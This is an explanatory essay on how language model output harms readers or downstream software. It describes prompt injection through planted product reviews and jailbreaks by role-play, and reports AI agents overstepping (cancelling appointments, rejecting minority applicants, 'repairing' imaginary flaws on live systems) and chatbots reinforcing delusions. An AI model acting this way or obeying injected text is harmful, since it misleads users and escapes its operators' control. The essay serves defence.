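# Content-level and application-level risks from language model output

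## How model output reaches people and programs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing. Given a passage, the trained model computes which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next, appends it, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Its output is a string of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that put such a model inside ordinary software, and that software displays the chat window, searches the web, saves files and sends mail.

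Language model output can do harm in two ways. A person may read it and be hurt or misled, which is a content-level risk. A program may treat it as code, as a link to fetch or as a permitted command, which is an application-level risk. One sentence can carry both risks, because the same output often goes to people and programs at once.

### What an application puts around the model

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a model has no access to files or the operating system unless the application's developer supplies it.

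The application starts the model's input with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (the business that runs the service), and then adds the user's message. Often it also searches a collection of help pages, e-mails or reviews and adds the matching passages, called retrieved documents, so that the model can use material that was missing from its training.

The simplest thing an application can do with a model's output is display it. The application may also give the model tools, which are functions such as "look up a price" or "cancel an order". To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments, and the surrounding software runs the function. One of ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describes a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions about the returns policy from retrieved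 pages and uses tools to check prices and file returns. In another, the model writes database queries to answer questions such as which of two products will sell better.

Any program on the receiving end is a downstream system. The exact point where it interprets the text is a sink.

### One summary on three routes

An online shop might have forty customer reviews for a kettle it sells. The system prompt for the shop's assistant includes an instruction to summarize the reviews in a sentence or two. Software fetches the reviews, pastes them below the system prompt and sends the whole text to the model, which returns: "Boils fast. Several buyers report that the kettle's lid comes loose."

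A shopper reads this summary and decides whether to buy. If it wrongly criticizes the lids, she passes over a good kettle and the maker loses a sale. If it leaves out that the handle gets hot, she may burn her hand. In both cases, every program involved could have worked correctly, because the harm comes from what the words mean to her.

A browser has to display the summary before she can read it. The browser receives the summary inside a web page written in HTML, a markup language. In HTML, text between angle brackets controls the page's layout or gives the browser a script to run. The summary contains no angle brackets, so it appears on the screen as the model wrote it. The sink is the point where the browser parses the summary as part of the page.

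The third route leads to the stock database, which stores a note on each product for the purchasing team to read before reordering. To save the note, the shop's software puts the summary between single quotation marks in a command written in SQL, the language that most such databases use. The sink is the call that runs this command. The apostrophe in "kettle's" is the same character as the closing quotation mark. Unless the programmer has allowed for this, the database ends the quoted text after "kettle", tries to interpret the remaining words as SQL, and returns an error.

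Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to define their trust boundaries clearly. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and ought to undergo a check. The kettle summary and the reviews behind it cross four:

| Boundary | Less trusted side | More trusted side | What a check has to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews join the prompt | Anyone who can post a review | The model's input, next to the operator's instructions | Text that works as an instruction |
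| Summary enters the page | Model output | The shopper's browser, on the shop's own site | Characters that HTML treats as markup |
| Summary enters the query | Model output | The stock database | Characters that SQL treats as part of a command |
| Summary reaches the shopper | Text on the screen | A person about to spend money | False, unfair or dangerous statements |

Model output crosses a kind of trust boundary when a shopper reads it on a screen, though this stretches the term a little because the shopper is not a component of the system. That output needs to be checked for meaning, because software can handle every apostrophe properly and still pass along a false claim about a product's lid.

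### Attacks on the program that receives the text

The apostrophe in the kettle summary is an accident, but someone who knows how the database treats it can choose such characters on purpose. Security engineers had names for the resulting attacks long before language models existed. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, includes improper output handling in its list of ten major risks. Its entry, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, lists four of these older attacks as possible results when an application passes model output along without enough checking.

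In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a page that another person's browser loads from a site it trusts. The browser runs the script with the page's access, for instance to the visitor's logged-in session. In a harmless version, a reviewer puts HTML bold tags around a word, the model copies the tags into its summary, and the shopper sees the word in bold when the page should have shown the tags as text.

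In SQL injection, an attacker causes the apostrophe error deliberately. The attacker closes the quoted value early and adds their own SQL, which the database runs, allowing them to read, change or delete records.

In remote code execution, an attacker runs code of their choosing on a computer elsewhere. They can do this through a shell, the program that takes typed commands and starts other programs. Suppose the shop prints shelf labels by placing each summary in a shell command, and the summary for a camping chair is "Light; folds flat". A semicolon separates shell commands, so the shell prints a label with only the word "Light" and then looks for a program named "folds".

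In server-side request forgery, an attacker chooses an address and someone else's server makes the request. The server often sits inside a company network and can open pages that outsiders cannot. If the shop's server fetched every link in a summary to build a preview, a reviewer could supply the internal address of the staff canteen menu, and the preview would show the menu to shoppers.

### Attacks on the model's input

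Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. It is direct when the attacker is the person typing, as when a shopper persuades the assistant to answer in rhyme although the system prompt specifies plain prose.

Indirect prompt injection places instructions in material the model reads, and it usually affects someone other than the attacker. For example, a reviewer can add a line to a product review asking that any summary mention his cat, and shoppers who read a summary then see the cat mentioned. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of this attack in *Not what you've signed up for*, when researchers mostly assumed that anyone attacking a model would be its direct user. The instructions can be on a web page or in many other places. Microsoft, in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*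 (2025), lists e-mails, shared documents and the data that tools return, and notes that a plain text file is enough.

A jailbreak is a user's own prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. Greshake and colleagues describe the typical method as a made-up scenario in which the model has no restrictions. In a mild case, a model might refuse to insult people until a user asks it to play a rude waiter.

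Papers differ somewhat on what counts as "prompt injection". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the term for both direct and indirect attacks and see no need to separate them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the user's message impersonates something with more authority, such as the system prompt.

### Why a stranger's review can shape the summary

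The shop's programmer knows that she wrote the system prompt and strangers wrote the forty reviews, but most of that distinction is lost by the time the text reaches the model.

*Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes how an application prepares a conversation for a model. The application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content. A template then turns the list into a single sequence of tokens and inserts control tokens to mark where each role begins. OpenAI supplies a software library that does this for its own format. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains that the model receives one continuous prompt, although the chat window shows separate bubbles. Roles affect the model's output because it was trained to continue such sequences in a certain way. If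 the application leaves off the control token that opens the assistant's turn, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

Databases had a similar confusion between commands and data, which parameterised queries fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the two problems. In a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command with a blank in it and sends the value for the blank separately. The database never interprets the value as a command, whatever characters it contains, so the kettle's apostrophe is stored as part of the note. A model has no separate place for data, because it uses every token in the prompt the same way, to predict the next one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

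Control tokens are a weak substitute because they pass through the same learned function as all other text and an outsider can imitate them, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues. Even when the markers are genuine, the way a passage sounds affects how a model represents who is speaking more than the role tag does, as Ye and colleagues found when they examined models' internal states.

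Models can confuse a user's own remarks with text the user has pasted, even when nobody is attacking them. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes in a text and then types a stray remark underneath. When only a line break separated the two, every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. For example, one user wanted a technical question polished and added "I barely slept last night", and the edited question mentioned a sleepless night. Adding an extra blank line did not significantly improve any model's results. Explicit markers around the pasted text lowered the rate for 19 of the 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which fell from 19% to 2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 32% to 11.7%. When the prompt also told the models to leave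 out everything outside the markers, both of these models fell to zero, though Mistral Small 3.2 stayed at 12%.

These remarks contained no instructions, so the percentages are not success rates for prompt injection. They do suggest that a model guesses where boundaries are when the text doesn't mark them, and that marking them is worthwhile. An attacker, unlike a tired user, will write text to defeat the markers. That is presumably why *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

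Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by independent researchers, argue that it cannot in models of the usual design. Suppose that someone looks at a representation inside the model (the list of numbers that stands for a piece of text) and has to tell whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely beforehand, the lowest error rate that any method can achieve is

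P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie. It is 0 when they produce the same distribution of representations and 1 when the two distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even a perfect judge would be wrong 5% of the time, and only a TV of exactly 1 brings the error to zero.

In the model's first step, which looks up a vector for each token, trusted and untrusted text are certain to overlap, because the word "write" gets the same vector in a system prompt as in a kettle review. Later layers mix in position, role markers and surrounding words, which could in principle separate the two kinds of text. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap in those layers rather than deriving it, so the theorem establishes less than its title suggests. How much the two kinds of text overlap inside a particular model has to be measured, and the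 findings of Ye and colleagues are stronger evidence on that question. Pant and colleagues also exempt designs that process the two kinds of text separately, and systems in which a program outside the model decides which actions to allow.

Another complication for the shop is that the reviews are supposed to shape the summary. Microsoft points out that developers put text into a model's input so that it can influence the output, and that in many cases this influence doesn't affect security. A buyer who honestly reports a loose lid and a reviewer who wants the summary to mention his cat both change it through the same prompt and the same computation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose case studies include a review summariser much like this one, expect attackers to exploit this to promote their own products or disparage a rival's.

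The reviewer has no account on the stock database and can't edit the shop's pages, but words he chose can still appear in the model's summary, which the shop's software then sends to both. OWASP likens this to giving users indirect access to additional functionality. It advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to validate its output before a backend function acts on it. In the kettle example, the database code should treat the summary as no more trustworthy than the forty reviews.

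## What separates a content-level risk from an application-level risk

A content-level risk is the risk that the meaning of a model's output harms a person who reads or hears it, or leads that person to harm someone else. An application-level risk is the risk that software causes harm by parsing, displaying, running or acting on the output. The two risks differ in how the output leads to harm, and either can arise from an honest review or a planted one.

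### Harm as a function

When a person reads a piece of output, the harm depends on the output and on who she is:

content harm = C(output, reader)

When a program receives it, the harm depends on the output, the sink and what the program behind the sink has permission to do:

application harm = A(output, sink, permissions)

"Reader" means a particular person, including what she already knows and is about to do. A summary that wrongly calls a snack bar nut-free is dangerous to a shopper with a nut allergy but makes no difference to most others. Nobody has a formula for C or A, but the notation shows which facts someone needs before calling an output harmful.

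Accurate, harmless text can still create an application-level risk. Suppose a language model writes a product summary that correctly warns shoppers that "the kettle's lid comes loose." The warning does shoppers no harm and may prevent a scald. But if the shop's code pastes the summary directly into its stock query, the apostrophe in "kettle's" makes the command fail, so the purchasing team never sees the warning and reorders the kettle.

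Suppose the summary is the false statement "Safe to leave on with no water in it". It contains no apostrophe, angle bracket or semicolon, so the browser, the database and the label printer all handle it correctly, but a shopper who believes it may start a fire in her kitchen.

| Output | Shopper who believes it | Query that pastes the text in | Parameterised query |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The kettle's lid comes loose" (true) | No harm | Command fails, note lost | No harm |
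| "Safe to leave on with no water in it" (false) | Burns or a fire | No harm | No harm |
| "The kettle's safe to leave on with no water in it" (false) | Burns or a fire | Command fails, note lost | No harm |

A parameterised query stores the false claim without causing any problem in the database. But anyone on the purchasing team who later opens the note is a new reader, so C applies to them too.

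An application's permissions affect the risk even when the model's output is correctly formed. In one OWASP scenario for improper output handling, an application lets users ask for database queries in a chat window. A user asks for a query that deletes every table, the model writes it, and the database runs it. Escaping apostrophes would not help because the query is valid SQL, but the database would refuse it if the application's account had read-only access.

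OWASP also lists conditions that make improper output handling worse, and several fit the notation. When a model has more privileges than the end user, its "permissions" are too broad. Missing output encoding (rewriting characters so that a downstream system treats them as data) is a fault at the sink. Exposure to indirect prompt injection affects how likely the model is to produce a dangerous output, which neither function includes.

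Likelihood is what turns harm into risk. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, a paper from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, define risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity, given the context and the controls in place. A simple way to combine them is to multiply and add up over every output the model might produce:

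content-level risk = Σ P(output) × C(output, reader)

application-level risk = Σ P(output) × A(output, sink, permissions)

P(output) is the same in both lines. Someone who plants a review makes certain summaries more likely, which changes P(output) and can raise either risk or both. A shop can't yet calculate a number for either risk, though. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) calls estimating such likelihoods an open problem, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

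### Two tests

Based on the functions, one practical way to sort a harm is to remove one of the two routes and see what harm remains.

The first test is to suppose that a person sees the output only as inert characters, either printed on paper or encoded so that nothing in it loads, runs or responds to a click. Any harm she can still suffer, or do to others by acting on what she read, is content-level. For example, the false claim about the empty kettle is just as dangerous on paper as in a browser.

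The second test is to imagine that the program consumes the output and nobody reads it. Any harm that remains is application-level. In another OWASP scenario, a general-purpose model passes its reply directly to an extension that also has administrative functions, and the extension shuts itself down for maintenance. The shutdown may well harm people, for example by preventing them from placing an order, but that harm doesn't come from reading the reply.

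The second test also covers harms that involve no attacker or malformed command. Ghosh and colleagues describe an assistant that cancels a doctor's appointment to make room for work after its user asks it to plan the day efficiently. They also describe an agent (a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools) that sorts résumés and rejects applicants from a minority group. If the software sends the rejections without a recruiter looking at them, the harm is application-level, because a program acted on the output. The same assessment, word for word, causes a content-level harm if a recruiter reads it and rejects the applicant herself.

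Treating bias this way is useful because it identifies the last point where someone could have stopped the harm, though it may seem odd because most people would call bias a problem of content. That point is the software between the model and the outgoing mail in the automated version, and the recruiter in the other.

Sometimes harm remains after either test, as with the third summary in the table. The output then carries two risks, and removing one does not remove the other. A parameterised query saves the note but still leaves shoppers with a false claim. Correcting the claim to "The kettle's unsafe to leave on with no water in it" protects shoppers, but the apostrophe still breaks the careless query. Different people may well be responsible for fixing each fault.

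Both tests can miss a harm that requires both a reader and a program, such as a link that does nothing until a shopper is persuaded to click it.

### OWASP's changing list

OWASP separated the two kinds of risk in its first list for language models, in 2023. LLM02 was "Insecure Output Handling", and LLM09 was "Overreliance", in which a model produces incorrect information and presents it with authority.

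The 2025 edition renamed the first of these "Improper Output Handling" and moved it to fifth place. The entry covers insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of model output before it goes to other components and systems. OWASP contrasts this with overreliance, which it describes as depending too much on the accuracy and appropriateness of model output. This is close to the distinction between A and C. The contrast refers to a category from the older edition, since the 2025 list has no Overreliance entry and has "Misinformation" in ninth place.

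OWASP's examples cover more than its definition. In most of them, the model's output reaches a recognisable sink, such as a shell, a file path or an e-mail template. In the last one, a company uses a model to write code. The model may write insecure code or recommend a software package that doesn't exist, and a developer who looks for the package may download malware under that name. This is at least partly a content-level risk, because the invented name has no effect until the developer reads and believes it. OWASP's remedy, reviewing the code and verifying the packages, also depends on people.

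Some vendors use the term "improper output handling" much more broadly. PointGuard AI's glossary entry *Improper Output Handling* includes toxic language and confidently stated falsehoods among the risks, along with instructions that reach other systems. Someone who buys a product to prevent "improper output handling" could therefore get a content filter (a classifier that blocks text by its meaning) and still have database queries that break when the model's output contains an apostrophe.

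OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August 2026. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop of any entry, as the security company Invicti reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). But the entry now also includes terminals and code editors that process ANSI escape sequences, which are characters that control things like text colour and cursor position, and programs that automatically fetch whatever a model's output links to. Both additions are sinks, so the entry now covers more application-level risks.

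The drop in rank is weak evidence that these risks matter less. OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote by practitioners and the rest on a collection of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Rank is also relative, and Invicti attributes the drop to the entries above becoming more urgent.

Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh on the list. Practitioners had voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest disagreement for any entry. The entry also changed in a way that affects the line between content-level and application-level risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, misinformation now means wrong or misleading output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's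 action. OWASP, as quoted by Invicti, explains that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" when the answer drives a tool call.

Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket about it. An engineer reads the ticket and spends three hours looking for the flaw, which is a content-level harm. If the same assistant can write to the live system and "repairs" the imaginary flaw itself, the harm is application-level by the second test, because nobody had to read the output. Both count as misinformation in the 2026 list.

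OWASP now sorts these cases by what is wrong with the output. It classifies a false statement as misinformation, whether a person or a program acts on it, and unsafe handling of output as improper output handling. This makes sense because encoding can't make a false statement true. But readers can no longer tell from the label "misinformation" alone whether a person acted on the output before it caused damage.

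OWASP has a separate list for agents, first published in December 2025. The 2026 edition explains that one list covers a model that serves as a component inside an application, while the other covers a model that acts, with tools, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. The boundary between content-level and application-level risks is a different one, because either kind of model can mislead a reader or pass output to a dangerous sink.

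OWASP's (2025) agent list has one entry for code and another for persuasion. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes "Unexpected Code Execution" as agents generating or running unsafe code or commands without proper isolation or review. "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" covers confident, polished explanations that lead human operators to approve harmful actions. This second entry combines content-level and application-level risk. The explanation misleads the operator as a reader, as it would on paper, but the damage occurs when she approves the action and software carries it out. This suggests that human approval is also a sink of sorts, which output encoding does not protect.

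### MITRE's single weakness

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of the mistakes that lead to security vulnerabilities. A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone read, change or block something without permission. Each vulnerability in a particular product has a separate number that begins with CVE, and the organisation that files it can name the CWE entry for the mistake that caused it.

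MITRE's *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", covers both kinds of risk under one weakness. It applies when a product calls a generative model and does too little to ensure that the output fits the "intended security, content, or privacy policy". A shop that publishes an unfair summary that violates its content policy has this weakness, and so does a shop whose query breaks on the apostrophe in "kettle's".

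The rest of the entry is mostly about software. MITRE files it under "Improper Neutralization", the broad family that includes injection attacks. The only specific consequence it describes is the execution of unauthorised code or commands. Its only example is a graphical interface for ChatGPT that allowed cross-site scripting because it checked the user's input but not the model's output. The suggested mitigations are less specific to software. Running the model's output in an unprivileged space limits what a program can do with it, while a separate moderating component, or training on good and bad examples, could also reduce false or offensive text.

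MITRE discourages anyone from using CWE-1426 to classify real vulnerabilities, and gives two reasons: the entry may change a great deal, and people often misinterpret it. A working group wrote it in June and July 2024 and chose to publish quickly and add to it later. The entry concerns only the validation of output, so MITRE worries that people will apply it to other output-related faults. It asks analysts to look for a better-known root cause first, and suggests three:

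- CWE-77, command injection, for most cases that people call prompt injection.
- CWE-94, code injection, where output goes directly into a component that runs code.
- CWE-116, improper encoding or escaping, where the product should have encoded the output.

This advice reflects MITRE's view that many real vulnerabilities people attribute to prompt injection are ordinary injection, except that the dangerous text comes from a model instead of directly from an attacker. MITRE compares them to second-order SQL injection, in which an application stores an attacker's text and later pastes it into a command. The model, like the storage in that attack, is an intermediate step between the attacker and the command.

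Very few people have used the entry. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed three vulnerabilities under it as of July 2026:

| Vulnerability | Product | What went wrong | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62453 | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code | An authorised attacker could bypass a security feature on the local machine | 5 |
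| CVE-2025-31363 | Mattermost, a workplace chat program | The software didn't restrict which domains the model could contact, so a user could extract data through prompt injection | 3 |
| CVE-2025-55074 | Mattermost | The software didn't enforce access permissions on its agents plugin, so users could find out when others had read a channel | 3 |

The third case looks like a plain failure of access control. Its description doesn't mention model output, so it is a fair example of the misinterpretation MITRE has in mind. None of the three cases is about what a reader would take from the words, so nobody in this small record has used the "content" part of the definition. Three cases are too few to support much more than that, and they aren't a full count of vulnerabilities that involve model output, because MITRE directs analysts to other entries.

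### Safety and security

Content-level risks correspond to safety, and application-level risks to security, under some definitions of "safety" and "security" but not others. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes both terms as inconsistently defined among researchers, policymakers and practitioners.

The clearest proposal divides the two kinds of risk by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. For chatbots, wrong medical advice caused by gaps in the training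 data is a safety problem, while an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a model's filters and obtain malicious code or disinformation creates a security problem.

They support the division with an analogy from networking. Alice sends Bob a message, and noise on the line may garble it, so she adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the computation to see whether the numbers match. This catches accidental errors but not deliberate changes by Eve, who can compute a matching checksum for her version. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The damage to the message could be identical in the two cases, but the remedy is different because Eve can adapt.

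The analogy is a good argument for asking about intent, but it doesn't apply to every sink. The apostrophe in "kettle's" is an accident, so by this definition it is a safety problem, yet the harm is application-level. A parameterised query fixes it and also stops deliberate SQL injection. In the reverse case, a rival plants reviews so that the summary criticises a good kettle, which is an intentional attack with content-level harm.

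The same rule can also be a safety or a security requirement, depending on which source of risk one has in mind. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that requires approval for refunds above $50. The company loses the same money whether an attacker gets a model to break this rule or the model breaks it by mistake. The paper therefore doesn't use the two definitions to decide which rules to study. By the second test, a refund that software pays out based on the model's output is an application-level harm in both cases.

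Khlaaf, whose paper for the security company Trail of Bits came out two years before Lin and colleagues' paper, objects to defining safety as the prevention of accidents, because harm can come from a system that does exactly what its designers wanted. If the shop tells its assistant to leave burns out of the summaries and the assistant complies, a shopper may burn herself even though nothing malfunctioned and nobody attacked the system. Lin and colleagues could correctly reply that the shop didn't intend the burn, but their account of safety problems concentrates on failures and flaws, and an omission that someone ordered doesn't fit that account well.

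Khlaaf instead distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means preventing the surroundings, often an adversary, from harming the system. Threat modelling protects a system from outside harm, so Khlaaf considers it a poor way to measure the harms that the system itself poses. For example, the severity scores for the Mattermost vulnerabilities are based on how far someone can affect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a false claim about a kettle would score zero on all three.

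Whether harm flows into or out of the system doesn't distinguish the two risks either. In cross-site scripting, an attacker's text gets into the shop's page, which then harms a visitor. The harm flows both in and out, but all of it is application-level.

In NVIDIA's framework for agents, Ghosh and colleagues start with a distinction close to the one between content-level and application-level risks, but they don't keep it. They first associate safety with harmful content, bias and hallucination (a model's confident invention of facts), and security with adversarial threats to the application. A few paragraphs later, they make safety the umbrella term for unacceptable outcomes for people, organisations or society, "whether accidental or adversarial", and define security as the protection of the system and its assets from adversaries. They list security failures beside the safety harms these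 can cause. For example, prompt injection can lead to a dangerous tool action, and adversarial input can lead to misleading information. They then use "safety" and "security" interchangeably for the rest of the paper.

None of these works discusses kettles, but their definitions can sort two of the shop's cases:

| Way of dividing | An innocent apostrophe breaks the stock query | A rival's planted reviews turn shoppers against a good kettle |
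|---|---|---|
| Intent (Lin and colleagues) | Safety | A security breach that leads to a safety failure |
| Direction (Khlaaf) | Depends on whether the database counts as part of the system | Security on the way in, safety on the way out |
| Umbrella (Ghosh and colleagues) | Safety | Safety, with a security failure as the cause |
| Route of the harm | Application-level | Content-level |

The intent row is almost the opposite of what we would expect from the simple translation. Intent is still a useful category, because an investigator needs to know whether the reviews were honest, and the shop will need different defences against a determined rival than against a badly worded summary. But intent doesn't determine whether the shop should examine its claims or its database code.

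### Jailbreaks, faulty models and victims

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are ways a dangerous output can come about. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains on his blog that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his distinction. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted input to a prompt written by its developer, and an attack that doesn't rely on this joining isn't prompt injection. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model itself.

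Unlike him, the 2025 OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Pillar sees some logic in this, since both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input, but thinks grouping them hides differences that matter when choosing a defence.

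Jailbreaks and prompt injections, as Willison defines them, can each cause either content-level or application-level harm. The reviewer who gets his cat into the kettle summary uses prompt injection, and the only effect is on what shoppers read. Suppose instead that a developer trained the model behind OWASP's chat window to refuse requests to delete tables, and a user gets it to comply. The user has jailbroken the model, and the result is an empty database. In the formulas, both attacks change P(output), and what happens next depends on the reader or the sink.

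Both content-level and application-level risks can come from either the model or the system around it, so the source of a fault doesn't determine which kind of risk it is. If a shop's search fetches reviews of the wrong kettle and the model summarises them faithfully, the shopper is still misinformed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey that adopts the definitions of Lin and colleagues, says more generally that a well-aligned model can be part of an unsafe system, because unsafe behaviour can arise from tools, memory, retrieval and long chains of steps. A model's error can also cause application-level damage, as it does when the assistant "repairs" an imaginary flaw.

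This shortcut can also lead developers to choose the wrong remedy. MITRE notes that they may rely heavily on input filtering and on the model's alignment (its training to behave as intended), "assuming they are more effective than they actually are". A better model would make many bad outputs less likely, but it would not fix a query that fails on the apostrophe in an ordinary English possessive.

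Whether a risk is content-level or application-level doesn't depend on who is harmed. Ghosh and colleagues count negative effects on users, systems and third parties all as harm. If a false summary puts shoppers off a good kettle, the manufacturer loses sales even if it never sees the summary. This harm is content-level because it happens through people reading the output. Cross-site scripting is an application-level harm, but it can affect the person using the assistant, even when the summary she reads is accurate.

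## Harm that comes from reading the output

Content-level harm always involves a reader, but the reader isn't always the victim. The function C(output, reader) covers three routes from text to harm:

| Route | What the model writes | What the user does | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Abuse, encouragement of self-harm, or support for a delusion | Takes it to heart | The user |
| Mistaken reliance | A false or one-sided answer | Believes it and acts on it | The user, and sometimes people around her |
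| Misuse | Instructions, a plan or persuasive wording | Uses it against someone | Someone else |

A single conversation can cause harm in more than one way. If a chatbot agrees with a man that his doctor is poisoning him, it reinforces his delusion. If he acts on that false belief and stops taking his heart medicine, he may also be physically harmed.

### Direct harm

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her friends would be better off without her. If she reads a reply that agrees with her, she may feel worse and may go on to hurt herself. This can happen even if the reply contains no factual error and nobody else does anything.

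Delusions can grow in a similar way. A man writes that the planes over his house are following him, and the model asks what they did next. The application sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message, so the model is soon continuing a long text that treats his belief as true. This probably makes another agreeable reply more likely. OpenAI published an example of a better reply, in which the model tells a frightened user that no aircraft can put thoughts into his head and suggests that he talk to a friend or a doctor.

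Abuse is the simplest case, because it harms people as soon as they read it. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025), a survey of 372 studies, distinguishes explicit abuse, such as slurs, from hostility that depends on sarcasm, euphemism or a shared stereotype. It finds that most research focuses on slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label.

### From a small share to a large number

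OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of serious distress. The company wrote guides describing these signs, asked outside clinicians to review the guides, and used a detection system to flag matching conversations in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. The last column below converts the weekly shares into numbers of people.

| What the conversation shows | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per billion weekly users |
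|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

A billion users is a realistic scale. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At that scale, the suicide figure would be about 1.35 million. Google claims over 750 million active users for Gemini, so chatbots together probably reach more than a billion people, even though many people use both. OpenAI's percentages may not hold for Gemini, however. One person can also show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people twice.

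OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and compares detection to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, 100 in a million people have it. A test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people will flag 9,999 of them, about a hundred times the number of real cases. OpenAI tolerates some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss more people in real danger. The true shares could therefore be higher or lower than the published ones.

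Even perfect detection would measure only prevalence, which is different from harm that the model causes. The figures describe what users write. A user who mentions suicidal plans may have had them for weeks before she opened the app, and the reply may have persuaded her to call a helpline. A count of people harmed would need two more quantities:

people harmed = weekly users × share at risk × share who get a bad reply × share whom that reply harms

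If a model has a billion users, 0.15% of them are at risk in a given week (OpenAI's figure), 1% of those at risk get a bad reply, and 10% of those who get one are harmed, then the model harms 1,500 people a week. The 1% and 10% are invented and nobody knows the real values, so the true number could be far from this. But the calculation shows how a model could reply well to 99% of the users at risk and still harm many people.

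OpenAI's test scores don't show how often its models give replies about suicide and self-harm that fall short of the company's guidelines in real use. Its automated evaluation rated the October 2025 version of GPT-5 as 91% compliant with those guidelines on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose conversations in which a model was likely to fail, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It estimates that noncompliant replies about self-harm became 65% less common in real traffic, but this relative drop doesn't show how many remain.

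In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Time spent is a poor guide to distress, since teenagers may use ChatGPT briefly during a crisis or for hours on homework. On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published tests with more than a dozen teen accounts, in which ChatGPT did not reliably suggest a crisis hotline or professional help. OpenAI disputes that the tests reflect how its safeguards work, partly because parental controls may not have been fully active on the accounts.

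### Mistaken reliance

Reading a model's output can lead to harm when a user believes a wrong or incomplete answer and does something they would not otherwise have done. A tenant might ask how long he has to appeal an eviction, get the deadline for a different country, and appeal too late. An investor might put her savings into a fund because the model described it as safe and left out the fees. Checking the answer in time can prevent the harm.

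When output harms a reader, the model may not be entirely at fault. A patient may ask whether two medicines are safe together and forget to mention a third that she takes. The answer could be accurate for those two, yet following it could still make her ill.

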